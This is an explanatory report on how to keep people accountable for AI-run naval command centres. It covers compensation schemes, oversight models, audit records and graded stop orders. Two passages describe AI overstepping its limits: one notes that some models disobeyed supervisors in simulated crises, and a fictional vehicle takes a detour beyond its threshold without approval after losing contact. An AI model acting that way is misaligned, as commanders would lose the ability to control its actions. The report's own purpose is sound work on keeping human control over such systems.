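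In this first version, a war tort is a serious violation of the law of armed conflict for which a state is responsible, whether or not any individual is guilty. This mostly builds on existing law. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) similarly argues that military AI raises no unique problem for state responsibility, even if it complicates individual responsibility. Victims would still need to show that the state had broken the law.

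A later article with the same title, *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022), proposes that states pay for civilian harm from lawful acts as well as unlawful ones, so a family wouldn't have to prove that anyone was at fault. The family could be paid whether responsibility was spread across many people or no one was responsible at all.

Crootof argues that states should be the ones to pay because they have the money and decide which weapons to buy and how to use them. She thinks states may dislike blame more than expense, and cites the American response to Flight 655. The United States has had laws on paying for damage by its forces abroad since 1918, and Crootof says officials often find ways around their exclusions.

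Compensation might be too small to change what navies do. The settlement over Flight 655 came to about $250,000 for each of the 248 Iranian victims. At that rate, 40 deaths would cost about $10 million before adjusting for inflation, a small fraction of the price of a destroyer. The money would also come from taxpayers, and a government that paid quickly might avoid explaining what had happened. Payment without an explanation wouldn't satisfy Sparrow, who thinks relatives should learn who was responsible and why.

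Another approach is to assign duties before anything goes wrong. Simpson and Müller would have public authorities set the required reliability, engineers build to it and commanders stay within the approved conditions of use. For a command centre, a navy could name the person responsible for each step. A designer would list the situations the system handles badly, and a tester would state which conditions the tests covered. An approving officer would accept the remaining risk in writing, and the commander would set the area and the time limit. After a death, investigators could check whether any of these people had made a false statement or exceeded a limit. If nobody had, the investigators would have good reason to think they had found a true responsibility gap.

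The legal scholar Geoffrey Corn has proposed something similar under the name "procurement responsibility". As Crootof describes it, the officials who buy a weapon would answer for foreseeable failures in how they reviewed it. She rejects the proposal as another form of criminal negligence, but her objection is weaker if the penalty is dismissal instead of a war-crimes conviction.

Assigning duties to named people has its own risks. Officers change posts every few years, so the person who approved a system may have left before it fails, and would still have to answer questions about it. People can also start signing out of habit, without checking what they approve. Worst of all, a navy could set people up to take the blame by asking them to sign for risks they had no power to refuse. Each duty should therefore come with the right to say no, and with enough time and information to use it.

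Governments could also combine compensation with a public investigation. A commentary in Responsible Statecraft calls for independent investigators with binding access to evidence, modelled on international aviation rules, and for disclosure of the algorithms involved in a strike. Navies would resist publishing details that an enemy could use, but investigators could see secret evidence and publish only their conclusions. The investigators would also need the centre to have kept usable records.

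| Remedy | Punishment | Repair | Explanation | Prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War torts | None for individuals | Strong, because payment doesn't depend on finding a culprit | Weak, unless claimants can demand evidence | Moderate if payments are large |
| Duties assigned in advance | Possible if someone failed in a duty | None | Moderate, because it shows who decided what | Strong if people can refuse to sign |
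| Compensation with public investigation | None directly | Strong | Strong if investigators have full access | Strong if the navy acts on the findings |

A navy could adopt all three, but they can conflict. An engineer who may lose her job over a test she signed off on has a reason to say little to investigators. Aviation authorities therefore keep safety investigations separate from disciplinary and criminal ones, and often restrict how a court may use what witnesses told the safety team. A navy that did the same might punish fewer people, but it would probably learn more about why its system had killed someone.

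## What oversight arrangements have been proposed?

The published proposals would all keep people responsible for what military AI does. They differ mainly in how much those people would do while the system is running. None was designed for an AI-run naval command centre, but a navy could adapt most of them.

### Commanding a machine instead of controlling it

Hepworth and colleagues start from meaningful human control, the older phrase from the UN talks, and take four common elements of it from earlier reviews. These are that operators have the training and information to make good decisions, that they have the ability and time to intervene, that designers have tested the system enough to make it predictable, and that an accountability framework covers the system's whole life.

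Meaningful human command moves most of the human work to the period before the mission. A navy that wanted to try it would follow roughly these steps:

1. Months beforehand, it trains, tests and certifies the system for a type of mission.
2. The commander states the mission's purpose, priorities and desired end, and how much risk is acceptable.
3. The system offers several courses of action, with estimates of time and danger. The commander picks one and adjusts it.
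4. The commander sets thresholds beyond which the system must report or ask for guidance.
5. The system repeats the order back, so that the commander can catch a misreading.
6. The system then acts within those thresholds, sends updates and reviews its own performance afterwards.

The machine may also split its task and delegate the parts to other machines. One statement of intent could therefore govern a whole fleet of uncrewed vessels, although the commander would have written only the first order.

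Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional story set on land. A wounded soldier needs surgery, and enemy air defences rule out a helicopter, so the commander sends him to hospital in an uncrewed vehicle. The vehicle offers a fast but exposed route, a partly covered one and a slow, hidden one. The commander chooses the second, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and orders it to "notify me with a recommendation" if a deviation adds more than 5% to the journey time.

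Dust on the track forces the vehicle to slow down, which adds 2–3% and needs no permission. Then a fallen tree blocks the way. A detour would add 7%, so the vehicle requests guidance, but the message doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander hears about it partway through and approves.

The 5% threshold stopped working as soon as nobody could enforce it, though most people would probably want the vehicle to keep going with a dying soldier on board. A naval system with the same freedom might lose its link, follow a submarine into neutral waters despite orders to ask first, and seek approval later.

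After working through this story, Hepworth and colleagues revised the earlier ratings of which mission-command principles apply to machines. Shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative went from "Yes and No" to "Yes", two of them with qualifications, while mutual trust stayed at "No". The new ratings are weak evidence about real machines, because the researchers invented the vehicle and made it behave well.

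The main objection to meaningful human command is that its limits will be either too loose to constrain the system or too tight to be useful. With a 10% threshold, the vehicle wouldn't have had to request guidance about the tree, while a 1% threshold would have made it request guidance even about the dust. If 40 vessels each requested guidance twice an hour, two officers would receive 80 requests an hour but could review only 60 at two minutes each.

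Commanders can reply that they face the same problem with people, and that they learn from exercises where to set the thresholds. A navy could also separate the limits a system may break for a good reason, such as time or fuel, from those it needs permission to break, such as a border or a ban on using weapons. The commander in the story didn't make this distinction. Ordinary software could enforce the second kind of limit even when the link was down.

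Kate Devitt, who introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023, proposed an arrangement modelled on the medical directive, in which patients record beforehand which treatments they would accept. A naval commander could similarly record what a system may do if it loses contact.

DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, agrees that the Pentagon should stop judging AI by whether a human is in or on the loop, but defends the older phrase "meaningful human control". For DiNapoli, what matters most is how, and how far, people retain control over a process or system. Control over a process could include limits set in advance, so the two camps may disagree less than their slogans suggest. The Cove calls the rival formulas for human control "siblings" because they share the same law and differ over procedures, training and audits. Australia, where Hepworth serves as an army officer, hasn't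 chosen between them in its published doctrine.

### Five levels of human involvement

Annett and Giordano pair each of their five levels of autonomy with a human role and a safeguard.

| Level | What the AI does | Human role | Main risk | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Merges data and makes recommendations | Decides directly | Too much confidence in the output | People check and interpret each output |
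| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and makes predictions | Decides, with structured reliance on AI | People consider fewer options | People question the model's assumptions and logic |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks and adjusts them | Watches and can intervene | Passive monitoring | Fixed intervention points and compulsory reviews |
| 4. Conditional | Chooses and acts within defined missions | Designs and authorises beforehand | Responsibility spreads across many people | Built-in ethical limits and clear accountability |
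| 5. High autonomy | Directs itself in complex settings | Sets strategy, away from the moment of execution | Unclear responsibility, escalation and loss of command clarity | Institutional control, validation before use and limits in doctrine |

An AI-run command centre would be at level 4 if it kept to narrow missions, and at level 5 if it could reorder a fleet's priorities. The difference matters because the level 5 safeguards apply mainly before the operation starts. Officers might have to review the target list every six hours at level 3, whereas the only comparable check at level 5 might be a rule somebody wrote a year earlier, before anyone knew which port the fleet would attack or who would be living near it.

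Annett and Giordano define meaningful human involvement as the ability to understand, allow, challenge or override a system's outputs, either when it decides or "through upstream design authority". This definition is too generous for level 5, because under the second option an engineer who chose a setting last year would count as meaningfully involved in today's attack. They also warn that passive oversight and diffuse responsibility create the most dangerous conditions, which is a good reason for a navy not to rely on design authority alone.

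A single level is also hard to assign to a whole command centre, since it could route supply ships at level 4 and choose targets at level 2. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) deal with this by asking armed forces to specify which functions are autonomous and within what limits. A navy would therefore assign a level to each function.

A bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) would sort systems into only two levels, based on what could happen if they failed. Level 1 would cover weapon systems that pose little or no risk to human life or safety if they don't act as designed, and level 2 those that pose a moderate to high risk. The bill would also require the Pentagon to categorise AI capabilities that aren't weapons, so it might cover command software that Directive 3000.09 does not cover. Two levels would be easier to apply than five, but most of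 the important systems in a command centre would fall into level 2.

### SYNTHComm: the system performs, the human evaluates

Annett and Giordano propose a model they call synthesized command, or SYNTHComm. It gives AI more freedom to collect intelligence and classify sensor data, but requires immediate human evaluation and approval to choose and engage a target.

Three groups share oversight. Designers write the system's basic logic. Operational commanders set the mission's parameters and ethical limits. Field supervisors stay in contact with the system in real time and can override its recommendations or halt what it is doing. In a fleet headquarters, these would be the supplier's engineers, the admiral and the watch officers. The system must also warn people about faults in its own logic, sensors or behaviour early enough for them to respond before harm occurs.

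One proposal is an archive that continuously records the system's functions, its sequence of decisions and what the operators enter. The operators' entries could be especially useful. If the archive showed that an officer had approved 50 attacks after looking at each for two seconds, investigators would know that the approvals had been a formality.

The 2026 version adds compulsory checkpoints at defined thresholds of escalation. A navy could set these at the first use of a weapon, the first strike on land and any entry into another country's waters. At each checkpoint, the AI would stop, show an officer its evidence and wait.

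The obvious objection to this model is that it takes time. Annett and Giordano concede the delay but reply that it allows more accurate judgement, and that only people can assess whether an attack is proportionate. Their argument holds for a strike that staff plan over several hours, but not for a crew facing an incoming missile.

The later version partly deals with this by allowing more autonomy, with safeguards, when time is short, but it doesn't define how short. A staff that wanted to move faster could describe most wartime decisions as time-sensitive. A navy could prevent this by listing the exceptions, as the Pentagon's directive does for defence against incoming missiles, and requiring a checkpoint for everything else.

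SYNTHComm also depends on the supervisor staying in contact with the system. Sam Tangredi, a retired captain who teaches at the US Naval War College, argues that uncrewed systems will have to make lethal decisions without direct human input in wartime, according to Defense Daily's *Navy AI Expert*. A navy using SYNTHComm could instead order vessels to hold fire when they lost contact, but it would then lose some battles, or at least some vessels, that a less cautious navy might not lose.

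### What a destroyer's second-in-command should demand

Babick starts from what a ship can actually use. He is a retired naval officer, and in July 2026 he published a list of what a destroyer's executive officer, its second-in-command, should demand from onboard AI by 2027. The AI should:

- run entirely on the ship's own hardware and work just as well without a network;
- show its reasoning, its sources and how uncertain it is;
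- connect to the ship's networks without destabilising them;
- measurably reduce the crew's paperwork and mental load;
- fail gracefully, and loudly enough that the watch notices before the gap becomes dangerous.

Babick works for EdgeRunner and has deployed AI that runs locally at sea, so the first demand suits his business. The demand is still sensible because a ship can easily lose its communications links.

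One proposal would use AI for modest jobs, such as spotting patterns in maintenance records, summarising logs and helping sailors train. During a fire or flood, the AI could retrieve the right emergency procedure, but only from approved documents, because a plausible procedure that the model made up could kill someone. The proposal's author also warns that a model trained on peacetime sailing may give dangerously wrong maintenance advice in combat, when the crew runs the engines much harder.

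Before accepting any tool, the executive officer should ask whether there is a manual process to use if the tool fails, whether the watch has trained to work without it, and whether the crew's knowledge has moved into the software. Babick points out that satellite navigation eroded the US Navy's skill at navigating by the stars within a generation, and the Navy is still trying to recover it.

A ship that can do everything without AI needs nearly as many trained people as it did before, which removes much of the reason to buy AI. Babick responds that warships routinely carry backup machinery and should have backups for mental work too. This argument is persuasive for a destroyer, where people may die if the crew can't cope. It would be much harder to apply to an AI-run headquarters, because no practical number of reserve staff could take over hundreds of orders an hour.

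Babick doesn't propose letting AI issue orders. He holds a captain who accepts a machine's recommendation entirely responsible for the outcome. This keeps responsibility clear, but it is harsh on the captain if the machine's supplier concealed a defect.

### The Global Commission's proposals

The Dutch foreign ministry set up the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM). Its members included Horowitz, Cummings and Payne, who ran some of the experiments on automation bias, missile control and nuclear crises described earlier. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) covers all military AI, but several of its recommendations apply directly to command.

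Militaries should record the commander's intent at each stage of an AI system's life, including before anyone uses it in an operation. They should update rules of engagement and standing procedures to specify what the system is and isn't for. They should also list who is responsible for what, from design to retirement, so that nobody can later claim a decision was someone else's.

During an operation, the AI should alert a person if it meets an unexpected situation that could threaten the lives of civilians or others the law protects. After an unexpected output, the military should check whether people used the system as intended and reconsider whether to keep it in service. The military should also hold regular reviews after operations, and operators should have a secure way to report misuse or malfunctions.

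GC REAIM also describes four design techniques. Suppose a fleet's AI is planning to attack a fuel depot:

- People set the goal and make the morally important decisions, while the AI handles the other tasks. An officer might decide whether to attack the depot at all, and the AI would plan the route.
- The AI works inside moral limits that people set beforehand. It might be unable to plan any attack within a kilometre of a hospital.
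- The system shows officers evidence against its own recommendation, which researchers call "defeaters". It might report that its latest picture of the depot is six weeks old.
- The AI flags a "hard choice", in which no option is clearly better, and leaves it to a person. A night attack might endanger fewer workers but give the enemy time to move the fuel.

The third technique seems the most useful for a hurried officer because it draws attention to the weakest part of the case. The fourth depends on the AI detecting that a choice is hard, which it may be least likely to do when it has mislabelled the target with high confidence.

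GC REAIM insists that command responsibility is a relationship between people, and that nobody should apply it to people and machines. Hepworth and colleagues use more military vocabulary and suggest that robots could have the equivalent of a rank to show what they are fit to do. They also want people to remain accountable, but sailors who hear a system called a subordinate may think it can share the blame.

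The two proposals aren't independent. Hepworth sat on GC REAIM's expert advisory group and, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2025), helped to shape its work. Zena Assaad, one of his co-authors, was also a member. The proposals' agreement on recording the commander's intent is therefore weaker support for the idea than if two separate groups had reached it.

A navy could object that GC REAIM's recommendations are too general to constrain anyone, because they don't specify how quickly an alert must reach an officer or how many alerts one officer can handle. GC REAIM says it made them adaptable so that states with different resources could use them. That is reasonable for an international document, but a fleet would have to set those limits itself before it could tell whether it was complying.

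### How the arrangements compare

The table leaves out the five levels because Annett and Giordano offer SYNTHComm as the arrangement for all of them.

| | Meaningful human command | SYNTHComm | Babick's demands | GC REAIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits? | Certifiers, then the commander for each mission | Designers and commanders | Ship's officers, using approved documents | States and their militaries |
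| What needs prior approval? | The mission, and steps beyond the commander's thresholds | Engaging targets, and steps at set thresholds | Every decision, because AI only assists | The use of nuclear weapons; states decide the rest |
| Who can stop the system? | The commander, by implication | Field supervisors | The crew, who can work without it | Operators, where the design lets them override it |
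| What happens when communications fail? | The machine may exceed a threshold to serve the commander's intent | No specific rule | The AI keeps working on board | Each military's procedures decide |
| What record survives? | A mission log and the machine's own review | An archive of functions, decisions and operator inputs | The sources and reasoning behind recommendations | An audit trail and incident reports |

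The proposals differ most in the row on communications. Meaningful human command gives the machine more freedom when it loses contact. SYNTHComm has no rule for lost contact, the situation its supervisors most need to plan for. Babick avoids much of the problem by keeping the decision-makers on the ship. A navy could combine parts of all three, with SYNTHComm's checkpoints at headquarters and Babick's standards on each ship, but it would then need its own rule for uncrewed vessels that could reach neither headquarters nor a crewed ship.

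### Would anyone read the records?

An AI that issued 240 orders an hour would produce 5,760 records a day. At two minutes each, a person would need 192 hours to read them.

Records also do little to help an officer during a battle. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* describes a hypothetical naval intelligence officer whose system identifies an attack craft with 94% confidence. She has time to read the number but not to ask what else the object might be.

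Decision records are mainly for people who review events afterwards. The USS Vincennes tapes corrected the crew's account, but they didn't show what the officers had done at their consoles. A command centre should therefore record what officers saw as well as what the software did.

GC REAIM asks for an audit trail that includes the model's settings, training data, software updates and outputs, and records when people intervened. For an AI-run centre, the record of each important order would also need the contents of the system's memory, the sources it consulted, the options it rejected and the commander's intent at the time. The record should keep these facts separate from the AI's written explanation. The navy should store a copy off the ship, in case the ship sinks, and in a place where the AI can't edit it.

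As with live orders, a navy could review the most consequential records, including those of near misses, and sample the rest. It would also need to give somebody outside the command access to the archive, since an officer whose career depends on what the review finds has little reason to look for problems.

### Stop orders that don't leave a fleet undefended

Suppose an AI-run centre is coordinating the missile defence of six ships, searching for submarines and directing a strike on a port. The admiral learns that the strike plan relies on false coordinates, but her only control switches off everything. If the crews then need five minutes to rebuild the shared picture, they won't have it in time to stop a missile that arrives 33 seconds after it appears. Knowing this, she may hesitate to use the control.

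Annett and Giordano want intervention to be immediate and easy to reach, and they include a way to cut off a mission. They don't describe what a fleet should do next. A workable system would need several kinds of stop order:

| Stop order | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel | One order and any orders that depend on it | Everything else |
| Cease attacks | All new attacks, and those still possible to recall | Defence, search and the shared picture |
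| Freeze | All new orders from the AI | The last plan a person approved, and each ship's own defences |
| Hand over | All the AI's functions | Command by the crews and staff, using manual methods |

In this example, the admiral would order the fleet to stop attacking but keep its missile defence running. This solves most of the problem, but only if the fault is only in the strike plan. If the shared picture is wrong, the missile defence will use it too, and the fleet may shoot down an airliner while the admiral believes she has made the fleet safe. Each ship therefore needs sensors and a defence system that can work without headquarters, as Aegis ships have now.

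Stop orders also shouldn't depend on the AI's cooperation. Since some models have disobeyed supervisors in simulated crises, ordinary software outside the model should block its messages and confirm this to the admiral. The centre would have to tell crewed ships which orders it had cancelled and ask them to acknowledge.

An uncrewed vessel that has lost contact can't receive a stop order. A navy could program it to stop attacking unless it regularly receives a signal to continue. An enemy could then halt the attack by jamming the signal. Letting the vessel attack without the signal is usually worse, because commanders couldn't call off the attack if the target turned out to be a ferry or the war had ended. Missile defence is an exception and should continue without the signal.

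### What has been tried

Meaningful human command is still only a proposal. Hepworth and colleagues say that their vehicle is fictional and describe shared understanding between people and machines as an open research problem. Existing studies measure people's understanding of the machine, but not the machine's understanding of people. The closest thing to a trial in the published work is probably the British Intelligent Ship, whose agents worked from naval orders in a simulation. The War on the Rocks author has tried commanding agents through intent, but only to buy computer parts at home.

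Annett and Giordano report no trial of SYNTHComm. Babick proposes standards for others to test, and says a tool should be shown to work at sea rather than in a vendor's demonstration.

Of the proposed arrangements, GC REAIM's include the most measures that armed forces already use. Militaries routinely investigate incidents, keep logs and hold reviews after operations, and the British defence ministry's directive on dependable AI has a section on auditability and traceability. The design techniques GC REAIM proposes come from research papers, and it doesn't report any tests of them in a command centre. According to a document published by the Spanish Foreign Ministry, governments took note of GC REAIM's report at their 2026 summit on military AI, but this doesn't commit them to following it.

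A navy could test stop orders fairly cheaply during a fleet exercise. An umpire could tell the admiral that the AI's picture of the situation was unreliable, then simulate an incoming missile two minutes later. The navy could measure how long she took to choose a stop order, how many vessels obeyed it and whether the crews could still defend their ships.
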